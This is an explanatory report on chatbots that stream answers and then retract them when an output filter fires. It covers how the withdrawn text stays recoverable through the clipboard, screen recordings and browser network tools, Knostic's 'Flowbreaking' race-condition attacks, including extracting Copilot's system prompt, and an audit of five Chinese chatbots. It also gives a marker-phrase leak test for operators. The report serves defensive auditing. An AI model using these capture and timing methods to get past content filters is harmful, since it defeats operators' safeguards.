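# Retracted chatbot answers: how withdrawn text stays recoverable and how to prevent it

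## How a chatbot takes back an answer, and why the text survives

A chatbot answers typed questions with a large language model, software that builds text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many companies that run chatbots also run an output filter, a separate program that checks what the model writes and can block it. They use filters to keep out material they do not want to publish, such as instructions for self-harm, and in China to comply with censorship law. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter sometimes flags a passage that the user is already reading. Some chatbots then delete the answer from the screen and show a stock message instead. A retraction is the removal from the screen of all or part of an answer that the user's device has already received.

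Retracting an answer does not delete other copies of the text. The user may have copied a paragraph or recorded the screen, and the browser can show what arrived over the network. Capture means keeping a copy of text that a chatbot later retracted. Some people do it to get forbidden material, and others to save an email or a piece of fiction that the filter deleted by mistake.

A retraction removes an answer that the model has already written. When training has taught a model to decline a request, the model writes only a refusal, so there is no answer to retract. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle questions about elections, calls this kind of adjustment to the model "passive" moderation. Retraction is possible only with "active" moderation, in which an additional layer assesses the response, stops it and returns a fixed message. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini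 both did this with a question about elections in July 2024.

### How the text reaches the user

A language model writes in tokens, which average about four characters of English, and a long answer can take many seconds to finish. Chatbots commonly stream the answer so that the user can start reading before it is complete. The company's computers (the server) send it piece by piece while the model is still writing, and the client (the user's browser or app) adds each piece to the page.

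For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues decrypted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) in March 2025. All five used server-sent events to send their answers in small pieces. Kimi sent the word "Opium" in two halves when writing about the Opium Wars, and Qwen sent a couple of words at a time.

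WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, a chapter of the standard that defines how web pages work, describes the method. The server holds the response open and keeps writing short text messages into it, instead of ending it as it would an ordinary web response. Each message consists of labelled lines and ends with a blank line. Lines labelled "data" carry the content, and an optional line labelled "event" gives the message a type. When the blank line arrives, the browser hands the message to the chatbot's script in the page, which changes what the user sees.

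The programmers choose the types and write a function for each one. The standard's own example has two types, "add" and "remove", but the standard attaches no effect to either word. A simplified chatbot stream that ends in a retraction could look like this:

```
event: add
data: The word is slang

event: add
data:  for a large

event: remove
data: answer

event: add
data: Let's try a different topic.
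```

The browser treats all four messages alike. On the third, the script clears the answer, and after the fourth the user sees only the stock sentence. The device still received the words "The word is slang for a large", and the "remove" message only added more data. The standard has no way to recall a message. It defines four labels: the two above, "id", which helps a browser resume a broken stream, and "retry", which sets the wait before reconnecting. Browsers ignore any other label. Cutting the connection doesn't help much either, because the browser discards only the unfinished message and has already passed every earlier one to the page.

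The "remove" type also occurs in practice. Ablove and colleagues saw Kimi deliver a list of web search results, send a "remove" message for them, and then report that its content filter had stopped the answer.

### A retraction, step by step

Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security firm Knostic, inferred the sequence from the outside in 2024. In *LLM Flowbreaking*, he called his account of the architecture a best guess, since companies rarely publish how their filters fit together. The traffic that Ablove's team decrypted supports his account for the Chinese services and shows the details of the signals.

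1. The user sends a question. The company may filter the question itself, and a block at this point leaves nothing to retract. Qwen handled such cases by returning an error code before it opened a stream.
2. The model begins to write and the server begins to stream. Every web response opens with a status number, and a stream of server-sent events has to open with 200, the number for success. The server therefore reports success before anyone can tell what the answer will contain.
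3. The output filter reads the growing text in parallel, and flags a passage some time after the server has sent it.
4. The server stops the answer and sends a signal. It can no longer change the status number, so the signal has to travel as a further message. DeepSeek normally closed an answer with the reason "stop" and closed a filtered one with "content_filter". Qwen sent an error that named the output stage.
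5. The client's script removes the answer and shows the stock message.

The signal can use a different connection from the text. Evron lists other channels that could carry it, and Doubao sent its pop-up notices through a separate connection that stayed open for the whole session.

Evron thinks the filter acts late because the developers gave up some safety for speed, since users dislike waiting at an empty screen. The filter can also be late because very short pieces of text are hard to judge, because the company has set a high threshold for intervention, or because a busy filter falls behind the model. The alternative is to hold text on the server until the filter has passed it, which adds some delay.

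Two of the five Chinese services departed from the sequence. Doubao stopped abruptly and appended a sentence of refusal as if it were the rest of the answer. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes no more than a word or two. An auditor should therefore distinguish what the user saw from the delivered text, meaning everything the client received, shown or not. With Baidu-Chat the two differ by nearly the whole answer, and DeepSeek and Qwen had often delivered most of an answer before withdrawing it.

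### Why each kind of capture works

When a user copies a passage, the operating system stores a second copy in the clipboard, outside the part of the page that the chatbot's script clears. Deleting the original doesn't change that copy.

A screenshot or screen recording captures the answer as an image, and deleting the answer later doesn't change what was already captured. People used to have to retype the words from a recording, but with "video scraping", software reads the text from the images. Screenshots are enough for many people. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user describes asking for routine things like an email about a survey deadline, watching the answer appear and vanish, and taking quick screenshots to keep it.

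Retracting an answer changes the page but not the browser's network record. Browsers include developer tools, which programmers use to debug web pages, and these can list the responses a page has received and their contents. Evron published a screenshot in which a ChatGPT answer is gone from the page but still legible in the stream of data beside it.

Copying text by hand or taking a screenshot works only if the text appears on the screen and the person acts before it is deleted. A chatbot client that deletes answers faster will therefore stop some people from saving them. In a screen recording that is already running, faster deletion only reduces the number of frames that show the text, and it doesn't change the network record. Most of a filtered Baidu-Chat answer never appeared on the screen, so no screenshot could have captured that part, but Ablove's team still read it in the network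 traffic.

Encryption does not prevent the user from recovering a retracted answer either. Chatbots encrypt the connection between server and client, which stops a stranger on the same network from reading the answer. But the client has to decrypt the answer to display it, and the client belongs to the user. Ablove's team could decrypt everything because they controlled the browser.

### A restriction that only the client enforces

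Security engineers knew of this problem long before chatbots. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists it in its public catalogue of common software weaknesses as *CWE-602*, "client-side enforcement of server-side security". The weakness arises when a server relies on the client to carry out a protection that the server needs. Anyone who controls the client can change it and so switch the protection off.

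MITRE's example is a program that lets people change the address on their account. The client has the server check the password and, if the check succeeds, sends the command to change the address. The server carries out any such command without confirming that the sender passed the check, so an attacker can edit the client to skip the check and send the command anyway. MITRE calls this a fundamental design flaw and recommends repeating on the server every security check that the client performs.

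Retraction fits the entry, though loosely. The example concerns data the client sends to the server, whereas a retraction concerns text the server has already sent to the client. The company also runs the check in the right place, on the server, and relies on the client only to hide the text. The chatbot's position is worse than the example's in one respect, because nobody has to tamper with anything to recover the text. An unmodified browser that carries out the "remove" message as intended still has the text in its network record.

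Repeating the check on the server would therefore change nothing, so MITRE's remedy has to be adapted. The server must also hold back each passage until the filter has approved it, so that withholding the text doesn't depend on the user's browser.

MITRE sees some use in client-side checks. They give honest users quick feedback about mistakes and save the server a little work, and input that the client should have rejected can alert the company to an attack. Retraction can similarly spare readers who did not want to see the text, but it cannot stop a reader who wants the text from recovering it.

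### How people noticed

Ordinary users were the first to see chatbots retract answers. 404 Media's *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* reported on a Reddit user who asked Microsoft Copilot what a slang word meant. Copilot wrote most of a harmless, dictionary-like definition, stopped mid-sentence, deleted the text and suggested a different topic.

In late November 2024 Knostic named the pattern "Second Thoughts" after demonstrating it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. Evron's post also uses the word "clawback". SiliconANGLE's *Knostic research unveils timing-based vulnerabilities in AI large language models* uses "take back", and reported that Knostic had used such methods to extract the system prompt of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. Anyone searching for earlier incidents will need all of these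 names.

Besides naming the behaviour, Knostic proposed a new class of attack, "Flowbreaking", alongside two that the field already recognised. Jailbreaking gets a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injection puts hostile instructions into text that an application passes to its model. Flowbreaking would cover attacks on the parts around the model, for example by putting a filter out of sync with the text it is supposed to check. Knostic sells access controls for language models, so it has a commercial interest in promoting a new category of threat.

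Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to introduce the idea of prompt injection, responded within days in *LLM Flowbreaking* (Willison, 2024). He had seen several retractions. In the most striking, in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2 was cleaning up a podcast transcript for him and deleted the almost complete result because the hosts had started to talk about bomb threats. He had saved retracted text by copying and pasting it, and he mentioned video scraping and the browser's network tools as other ways to do so. He was not sure that any of this amounted to a completely new class of vulnerability. He argued that anyone who displays output to users should expect them to be able to keep it, since screen capture software is everywhere. He suspected that retraction was closer to "safety theatre" than to a serious safeguard.

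On retraction, Willison has the stronger argument. An old catalogue entry describes the weakness well enough, and Evron himself compares his attacks to race conditions, a long-known kind of fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. He also reports that the specialists he polled could not agree on what to call the problem, so he chose a name by majority vote. Knostic's wider point has some merit, though. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, highlighted it in *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs* (2024), noting that the attacks exploit the code around the model rather than the model itself. A company that tests only how its model responds to hostile questions would never find this fault, because the model could pass every test while the client still received text that the filter had rejected.

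DeepSeek then made retraction familiar to many more people. When its app topped the download charts in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it typed out paragraphs on subjects the Chinese government censors, then replaced them with an apology and an offer to talk about something else.

### Which chatbots still retract in 2026

The clearest case in 2026 is Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's Gemini models. Users reported that its filter began behaving differently on about 11 March. The opening post of *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes the old behaviour as a soft stop, in which the filter cut the answer off but left the earlier text on the page. After the change, the whole answer disappeared and a "Content blocked" notice replaced it. *Content blocked bug*, another thread on the same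 forum, gives a matching account.

A Google representative replied that he had not seen the change, that the system generally seemed to be working as intended, and that he would like a screen recording, which Google needed before it could look into the retractions. Some users did capture retracted answers. One posted the closing lines of a story scene, taken from a recording and translated from Russian, in which a young man touches his neck after someone has removed a collar from it. Another replied that it was impractical to record every session in case of an unpredictable deletion. Elsewhere in the thread, one user reported that the block had come too fast for a screenshot, and another complained that more than 11 days had passed without an explanation. A later post, written after Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash, still describes the filter as deleting entire messages after the model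 has written them.

Forum complaints don't show how often Google withdraws an answer, because the people who post them are the ones it annoys. They are good evidence that it happens, since many users describe the same change and several supplied images. Some users saw the block arrive halfway through an answer, while others saw a complete answer appear and then vanish. When the complete answer appears first, the user's device receives more text than it did under the old soft stop, which cut the stream at the offending passage, even though less text stays visible.

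It is harder to establish whether the other large chatbots retract answers. OpenAI's own descriptions of ChatGPT don't mention retraction. *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* states that OpenAI will typically warn the user or block the model from responding. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated check that may run before ChatGPT returns an answer on those subjects. After the check, the answer continues or ChatGPT may withhold it. Such a check avoids the problem if the server holds the text while the check runs. Neither document rules out retraction on other subjects.

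Answers in Microsoft 365 Copilot were still disappearing in June 2026, though not necessarily because of a filter. Nguyen (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, traced one user's trouble to a service incident in which Copilot could begin an answer and then replace it with the message "Something went wrong". A retraction by a filter looks much the same to the user, so an auditor who watches only the screen may mistake a technical fault for a retraction, or the reverse.

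MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) reported that in August 2025 DeepSeek wrote a long answer about a protest in China that month and then erased it, and that the group's researchers captured the text. MRC is an advocacy group openly hostile to the Chinese government, but its account agrees with Fortune's and with what Ablove's team found in the traffic. It is less certain whether DeepSeek still behaves this way at the end of 2026, since all five of the Chinese services changed repeatedly during 2025.

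Failing to reproduce a retraction is weak evidence that a chatbot can't retract answers. Evron found that questions that triggered retractions stopped doing so within hours to weeks of their first use, though the design that had allowed the retraction could remain in place. A buyer will learn more by asking the vendor whether text leaves the server before the filter has approved it.

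## Finding out what the user's device has received

A company that runs its own chatbot can test whether text leaves the server too early. It sets the output filter to block a harmless marker phrase, gets the model to write that phrase, and records what the model wrote, what the client received and what the screen showed. Any text that the client received but the screen no longer shows has leaked. A buyer who has no control over the filter can ask the vendor to run the test and share the records.

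A marker phrase makes the test harmless and repeatable. Without one, a tester has to get the model to produce forbidden material, which it may word differently on the next attempt. One user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today* argued that Google's own testers should be able to reproduce the disappearing answers without users' recordings, and a marker phrase would let them do so on demand.

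### Running the test

1. Pick a phrase that no ordinary answer would contain, such as "copper walrus nineteen", and add it to what the output filter blocks. An exact match may take less time than the filter's usual check, and the test would then understate how much text escapes. The new rule should therefore wait until the usual check has finished.
2. Put the marker in the system prompt, with an instruction to use it about 100 words into a long answer on some dull subject. Don't type it into the question, because an input filter might then stop the test before the model writes anything, and the client's record would contain the phrase whatever the server did.
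3. Save the model's answer on the server before the filter acts on it.
4. Record everything the client receives, over every connection it opens, until the answer has settled.
5. Record the screen over the same period and save the text left on it at the end. The final text alone is not enough. Ablove and colleagues used a program that saved the finished page, and it missed answers that had appeared and gone.
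6. Remove the rule and run the test again. The marker should now turn up in all three records. If it is missing from the client's record, the recording method is faulty and an earlier clean result means nothing.

Suppose the model writes 300 words and the marker starts at word 101. These are some of the possible results:

| Client received | Screen shows at the end | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stock message only | Stock message | The server held the answer back. No leak. |
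| Words 1–100 | Words 1–100 and a notice | The filter stopped the stream in time. No leak. |
| Words 1–100 | Stock message | The marker stayed on the server, but 100 harmless words leaked. |
| Words 1–160 | Stock message | The marker leaked, along with the text around it. |
| Words 1–300 | Words 1–20 | The whole answer leaked, and the page hid most of it. |

The exposure window is the text the client receives from the first offending word until the stream stops. In the fourth row it was 60 words, counted from the start of the marker. The window's length measures how far the filter lags behind the model, and it is the number to monitor when someone changes the filter.

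Comparing the last two records misses a failure if the page leaves all 160 words on display, because the records match even though the user has read the marker. An auditor should therefore also search the delivered text for the marker. Words that appear on the screen but not in the delivered text usually don't indicate a failure. Baidu-Chat's suggestion to change the subject, for instance, came from a script on the page, not from the model.

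### Searching the recording

A plain search can miss the marker even when it is there, because servers often compress or encode what they send. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of what chatbot websites pass on about their users, decompressed and decoded the traffic before searching it. The marker may also arrive in fragments, as the word "Opium" did from Kimi, so the auditor has to join the pieces of the answer first. Formatting causes false alarms when the stream carries asterisks where the page shows bold type. Reducing both versions to plain words before comparing them helps prevent this.

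The auditor should also look for retracted text outside the answer stream. *Tracking Conversations* describes a search for chatbot-generated conversation titles as well as the text of prompts and answers, and it separates traffic to the chatbot's own company from traffic to others. If a chatbot bases its titles on the answer, a phrase from a retracted answer could remain in the list of past chats. Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao's page fetched a list of messages containing a shortened copy of each answer, and that Qwen's page made a separate request for suggested follow-up questions. On another chatbot, a similar message list or set of suggested questions could contain words from a blocked answer. A stored copy of the conversation could too, so the auditor should reload the page and search again.

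Chatbots that search the web or show their reasoning, the working that some models write out before they reply, deliver more than the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers on politically sensitive topics. In nearly every case it illustrates, the reasoning contained many more words relevant to the topic than the answer did. The model itself left that material out of the answer, so this was not retraction. But a company that sends the reasoning to the client and filters only the final answer will deliver whatever the reasoning contains. The marker test therefore needs a second run with the phrase in the reasoning, and a third with the phrase in a web page that the chatbot retrieves.

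The messages may also include the filter's own labels. Baidu-Chat's messages had a field called "isSafe", and Qwen's client received topic tags such as "Politics" and "Core Socialist Values" for questions that the filter had let through. These labels let outsiders see how the company classifies a conversation, even though they contain no forbidden text, and the client rarely needs them.

### An audit of five Chinese chatbots

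Someone outside the company can't save what the model wrote on the server but can still compare the other two records. Ablove and colleagues did this for their five services between 9 and 16 March 2025 and presented the results at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. Their study is the most thorough public measurement of retraction among the sources discussed here, and much of the procedure above follows its method.

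The test set had 80 questions meant to trigger censorship, compiled with the help of three experts on information controls in China. Each question was written in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 versions. Each service received every version five times with web search enabled, for 1,200 tests per service.

A program operated an ordinary browser. It opened a new chat for each question so that earlier questions couldn't influence the answer. It then typed the text one character at a time with realistic pauses and saved what the page showed. If a service returned an error for too many requests, the program retried the question later. The researchers stored the decrypted traffic from every test.

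They then searched each service's traffic for the answers separately, because each company arranges its messages differently. They first searched for the text of the question to find the requests belonging to that chat. Qwen's client made one request to open the chat, a second that the server answered with the stream of text, and a third when the answer was complete. They identified the field in the stream that held the answer, joined its pieces and compared the result with the saved page. Where the two differed, they looked for the message that had caused the difference.

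When they asked Qwen, "Who is the leader of China?", the client received a complete two-sentence answer that named Xi Jinping and described him as president and as influential through his position in the Communist Party. The page ended up showing neither sentence. Instead, it reported a problem connecting to the model and then warned that the output "may contain inappropriate content". By the test above, the whole answer leaked. Because the message began with a connection problem, a user could easily have blamed the network.

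The other services handled the same question differently. DeepSeek accepted the question and then blocked its own answer in at least four of the five runs in every language. Kimi blocked the question itself in Simplified Chinese but not in Traditional Chinese. An auditor should not assume that a result from one language or service applies to another.

### Where the services blocked

The researchers sorted blocks by the stage at which they happened. At the input stage, the service rejects the question before searching or writing. At the search stage, it stops before the answer begins, either before or after sending the client a list of web results. At the output stage, it stops or hides an answer that the client has already begun to receive. Users can't always tell from the screen which of these happened. In DeepSeek, a blocked question, a blocked answer and a refusal written by the model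 could look the same, so the researchers had to examine the network traffic to tell them apart.

The table counts a question as blocked if the service blocked it at any stage in at least one of five runs.

| Service | Questions blocked, of 240 | Stage with most blocks | What the client received when the service blocked at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output, 79% of blocks | The full answer, mostly hidden |
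| Kimi | 117 | Output, 53% | A shorter part of the answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output, 62% | Nearly the full answer |
| Qwen | 62 | Input, 74% | Nearly the full answer |
| Doubao | 14 | Input, 89% | Too few cases to compare |

Ranking chatbots by number of blocks gives a different order than ranking them by risk of leakage, so a company can't judge its exposure from the number of blocks alone. Qwen blocked about a third as many questions as Baidu-Chat, and it stopped most of them at the input stage, where there is no answer to leak. But when it did block an answer, it had already sent nearly all of the text.

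The number of blocked questions varied modestly by language. Baidu-Chat blocked 59 of the 80 questions in English, 61 in Simplified Chinese and 66 in Traditional Chinese, and Qwen blocked 16, 24 and 22. The blocked questions could differ even when the totals were similar. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked identical sets at the input stage in the two forms of Chinese and a largely different set in English.

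Some of the published counts don't agree with each other. The paper's text gives DeepSeek 143 input blocks, but 143 is 62% of DeepSeek's 230 recorded blocks, and the paper gives 62% as the share blocked at output. The text also attributes only 82 output-blocked questions to Baidu-Chat. Adding every question that Baidu-Chat blocked at another stage would bring the total to about 120, but the table lists 186. These look like errors in the write-up and don't affect the finding that text leaked. Ablove and colleagues have published the recorded traffic and matching page text for each test, so anyone who needs exact counts can recompute them. The data is also good practice for auditors learning to compare the two records.

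### How much text leaked

The slides for Ablove and colleagues' conference talk include a Baidu-Chat answer about the Cultural Revolution. The page showed one 28-word sentence, but the network traffic contained about 250 words, with sections on education, ideology and Mao Zedong's consolidation of power. Someone checking only the page would have seen a short, rather bland answer, with no error message to suggest that anything was missing.

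For the other services, the researchers had to estimate how much the client had received by comparing the lengths of blocked and completed answers. The averages were close for DeepSeek and Qwen, which suggests that the client usually received almost all of a blocked answer, although DeepSeek's blocked answers varied much more in length. Kimi's blocked answers were clearly shorter than its completed ones.

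This comparison is indirect because the completed answers respond to other questions, or to the same question on another run, and nobody outside the company knows how long a blocked answer would have been. If sensitive questions tend to draw longer answers, a blocked answer could match the average length and still be missing much of its text. A company auditing its own chatbot can avoid this problem by letting the model finish on the server and comparing the delivered text with the whole answer.

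Search results also leaked. Kimi stopped 121 times and Baidu-Chat 69 times after sending search results but before writing any of the answer, so the client already had the links. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question, Baidu-Chat 23.6, DeepSeek 18, Doubao 6 and Qwen 5.2. Some led to sites that China's national firewall blocks, including Wikipedia and the New York Times. DeepSeek returned Wikipedia links in 33 tests and blocked 28 of those, nearly all after it had begun to send the answer. A list of well-chosen sources can be as useful as the answer, so a filter that withdraws only the answer's text leaves much of the useful information in the traffic.

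Blocking also varied with whether the service searched. DeepSeek searched in 15% of the tests that got past its input filter. It gave an unblocked answer in 22% of the tests where it searched and 88% of those where it didn't. DeepSeek chooses when to search, so the difference may reflect the questions more than the search results. Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern, answering 65% of the time after a completed search. It therefore makes sense to audit with search on and with search off, since the text can take a different route in each case.

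### Why one test is not enough

Input filters in the study were very consistent. Qwen blocked 33 questions at the input stage in all five runs, which gives the 165 input blocks the researchers counted. Output filters were less consistent. Across the five services, Ablove and colleagues counted 349 questions that a service blocked at the output stage at least once, and only 29 of these were blocked there in all five runs.

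The likely reason is that an input filter checks the same question every time, while an output filter checks an answer that can vary between attempts. DeepSeek blocked answers to 70 questions at least once in five attempts each. It blocked 143 of those 350 attempts, so a person who asked one of these questions once would have seen a block about 41% of the time. That figure is somewhat high because it leaves out questions that could have triggered the filter but didn't in five attempts.

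A marker removes this source of variation because the model writes the same phrase each time. The timing still varies. A filter that keeps up with the model at three in the morning may fall behind at noon, so a leak may occur in only some runs.

An auditor needs enough runs to make it unlikely that every one misses the leak. If a leak occurs in 20% of runs, the chance that five runs are all clean is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so about one five-run audit in three will wrongly pass the chatbot. Thirteen runs have a 94.5% chance of revealing the leak and fourteen have a 95.6% chance, so an auditor who wants 95% needs fourteen.

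In general, if a leak occurs in a share *p* of runs, the auditor needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05:

| Share of runs that leak | Chance of seeing it in five runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

By the same arithmetic, a few clean runs prove little. A leak that occurs in 45% of runs has a 5% chance of not appearing in five runs, so an auditor who reports "no leak in five attempts" has ruled out only leaks that occur in about half of runs or more. By the same standard, fifty-nine clean runs would support a claim that fewer than one run in twenty leaks. With a marker and a script, that many runs take little effort.

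The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which may not hold for consecutive runs. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports an experiment that sent long collections of encyclopedia text to several companies' models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, rejected some of the requests as "high risk". Ten identical requests in a row were all rejected this way, but two earlier requests with the same text had gone through. If those were the only twelve requests, and each had the same chance of passing, the two passes would come first only once in 66 times, so something about the filter had probably changed in between. An auditor who had tested only in the first few minutes would have reached the wrong conclusion.

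The researchers there accepted a rejection after one run, but accepted a pass only after three in a row. Moonshot rejected the request before any answer began, so their case differs from retraction, but the rule also suits a leak audit because one leak proves that the design permits leaks, while a clean run proves little. Going by the table, three clean runs would be too few to rule out a leak, and the runs should be spread over different days and hours. To avoid burdening the companies, Ablove and colleagues ran each service's questions at most once a day, which also spread their five runs across the week.

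Each condition needs the full number of runs. Fourteen runs with the marker in the answer don't test the reasoning text, or the mobile app if the company tested only the website. It also helps to report the longest exposure window as well as the average, because a user needs only one long exposure to capture the text.

### How far the 2025 figures still apply

The figures cover five services during one week in March 2025. While Ablove and colleagues were working, Qwen opened to the public after being available only through Alibaba's console for businesses, and Baidu-Chat began offering DeepSeek's models alongside its own. The researchers warned in their slides that the leaks might not last. The figures are evidence of what such services have sent to clients, but they may not describe what Kimi or Qwen sends now.

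Location seems to have mattered less, at least outside mainland China. In February 2025 the researchers tried the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found the same message formats and similarly consistent input blocking. They did not test from mainland China, where a company could serve a different version.

The study also concerns political censorship, and its experts chose questions because they were likely to be sensitive. The figure of 186 out of 240 therefore doesn't show how often Baidu-Chat blocks ordinary conversation or how often a safety filter would block answers. The finding about delivery still applies to safety filters, because a filter that runs late lets text out whether it is checking for a politician's name or for instructions on making a weapon. The disappearing answers in Google AI Studio involved a filter with categories such as harassment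 and sexually explicit content, and the same marker test would work there.

Later tests confirm that DeepSeek continued to retract answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, describes a test in which its testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several names appeared, but the whole text vanished as the letters "Liu" began to appear, apparently the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the peace prize. The exposure window on the screen was almost zero. The client may have received more text than it showed, because a page can display text more slowly than it arrives. Confirming this would require inspecting the network traffic.

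The most recent test removes much of the doubt about DeepSeek's behaviour at the end of 2026. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) reports putting six questions about feminism in China to nine models, in Spanish and in Chinese, on the night of 17 November. In two cases, text appeared and then vanished. In one of them, the researchers asked DeepSeek whether Weibo and other Chinese platforms delete feminist posts or accounts, and saved its reasoning a few seconds later. By then DeepSeek had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them, including reports of accounts closed for "inciting gender antagonism". When the researchers looked again, a one-line refusal had replaced all of it.

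The text that vanished there was reasoning and search findings, so a filter check limited to final answers would have missed it. The test was also small. Six questions to nine models in two languages make 108 exchanges if the researchers asked each question once, and a single attempt would usually miss a retraction that happens one time in five. AIthropology Lab also relied on what the interface displayed, so it would have missed text that a service delivered without showing, as Baidu-Chat did in 2025.

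Some audits can't detect retraction because they bypass the web page. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly tests how OpenAI's GPT models and DeepSeek treat contested subjects. It uses the API, the connection through which other programs send requests to a model, partly because informal trials suggested that DeepSeek's API reproduced what users of the website experience. This is a sensible way to follow changes in moderation over time, but it doesn't show what the website's client received and then removed.

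The same gap affects companies that build their own chatbots on a model rented through an API. The vendor's tests cover the vendor's website, but whether withdrawn text leaks depends on how the company's own server, filter and page work together. The company therefore has to run the marker test on its own product, and repeat it whenever it changes the model, the filter or the page. It should also repeat the test on a schedule, because a vendor can change a filter without telling anyone, as AI Studio's users discovered in March 2026.

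## Judging how much harm a withdrawn answer can still do

A marker test counts leaked words, but the number of words doesn't determine the harm. Leaking sixty words from a summary of a novel does no harm, while leaking a one-word password can be disastrous. Before choosing a safeguard, a designer needs a threat model, which sets out whom the safeguard should stop, what that person can do, and what happens if they succeed. For a chatbot that retracts answers, the designer can build most of the threat model by asking who is reading, what the text is, and how much of it has to leak to cause harm.

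Readers differ mainly in how much they want the text. Someone who comes across it by accident, or who asked out of curiosity, will usually move on once it disappears. A determined reader can record the session, check the network record and ask again the next day. Output filters are inconsistent, as Ablove and colleagues found, so a later attempt may produce the whole answer. Designers should assume that a determined reader will end up with everything the client received across all attempts.

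The kind of text determines who gets hurt. A leaked salary harms a colleague, instructions for a weapon endanger strangers, and self-harm content endangers the reader. Some text harms nobody who reads it, and the company filters it because it would face a penalty for publishing it.

Whether stopping an answer early helps depends on how much of the text is needed to cause harm. If the harm builds up over several pages, a filter that stops the stream after two sentences prevents most of it. If one line is enough, a fast filter is hardly better than a slow one.

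### Short secrets

Ynet's *Israeli researchers discover method to hack AI* describes how a chatbot can reveal a boss's salary and delete it a moment later, one of the risks Knostic warned about in 2024. The article notes that users who record their sessions still have the figure. Nobody needs a recording, though, because a salary takes a second to read and is easy to remember, so retraction fails even when someone came across the number by accident.

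Stopping an answer partway through a secret may not protect the rest of it. A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 printable characters on a standard keyboard has 94^12 possibilities, about 5 × 10^23, which is far too many to try. If the client receives the first eight characters before the stream stops, only 94^4 possibilities remain, about 78 million. A computer can try them all quickly if nothing limits the number of guesses.

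A filter can't recognise a password until it has read most of it, and by then a server that sends text immediately has already sent that part. To protect a secret, the server has to hold back at least as much text as the secret contains.

Withdrawing an answer can make a leak worse. Chatbots invent facts, so an employee who reads that the company plans to close an office can't be sure it is true. If the chatbot then replaces the answer with a notice about confidential information, the employee has good reason to believe the claim.

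According to Ynet, Evron's remedy is "need-to-know" access based on the user's identity. If a model can't open salary records for a junior employee, it can't reveal them to that employee. The harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the loss. The owner of a leaked password can change it in minutes if the company notices the leak and says so, but a colleague who has read a salary will still know it.

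### Long technical instructions

If the client receives only the first 60 words of a 1,000-word set of instructions, those words are often general remarks that tell the reader little an encyclopedia wouldn't. A short exposure window is therefore tolerable for many technical subjects.

The harm a withdrawn answer can still do depends on how quickly it was withdrawn. In 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen often sent nearly the whole answer before withdrawing it, and a reader who has 950 words of a 1,000-word answer has the instructions. The harm also depends on where the useful information appears. A list of materials may come first, and someone who already knows the method may lack only one quantity or temperature, so an expert can gain more than a novice from the same fragment.

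Repeated attempts weaken the protection further, because the filter may stop each one at a different point and a patient reader can collect the pieces. A designer should judge the risk by what twenty attempts would yield. For instructions that could help someone kill many people, even a small chance of a useful fragment is too much, and the server should check all text before releasing it.

### Self-harm content

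The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025) notes that suicidal episodes are often fleeting, and that withholding the means of self-harm during one can save a life. The person may therefore be in danger during the same few minutes they spend reading the chatbot's answer. If the answer is retracted after ten seconds, they have already read part of it, and the harm doesn't depend on anyone keeping a copy. This evidence concerns access to means, so it doesn't settle how much harm a few seconds of reading does, but the stakes justify caution.

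The message that replaces the answer also matters. In an interview published by Psychiatric Times (2025), Dr Whiteside argued that chatbots should act as bridges, connecting with people in the moment and then guiding them towards human support and practical tools. A stock sentence that suggests changing the subject breaks that connection. Deleting the whole answer may also remove a helpline number it contained. Blocking every mention of suicide would do similar damage, so a filter has to distinguish advice on methods from supportive conversation.

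California law imposes a duty of this kind on operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) allows an operator to offer such a chatbot only if it has a protocol against "the production" of content about suicide or self-harm "to the user". The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The California Senate Judiciary Committee repeated the wording as existing law in its paper on a later bill, SB 300.

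The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* paraphrases the duty as preventing the "generation" of such content, which could cover text that the model writes but the server never sends. The statute's phrase "to the user" better fits text that is delivered. On either reading, an operator that relies on retraction is in a weak position, because it has already shown the user the content before retracting it. However, the law requires a protocol without requiring that it never fail.

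### Politically censored facts

Reading a fact that a government censors usually doesn't harm the reader, and the risk falls on the company. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, and that the country's internet regulator can fine or shut down companies that don't comply. A designer who lists such text as harmful is counting a penalty to the company as harm and should say so, because protecting the company and serving the reader call for opposite designs here.

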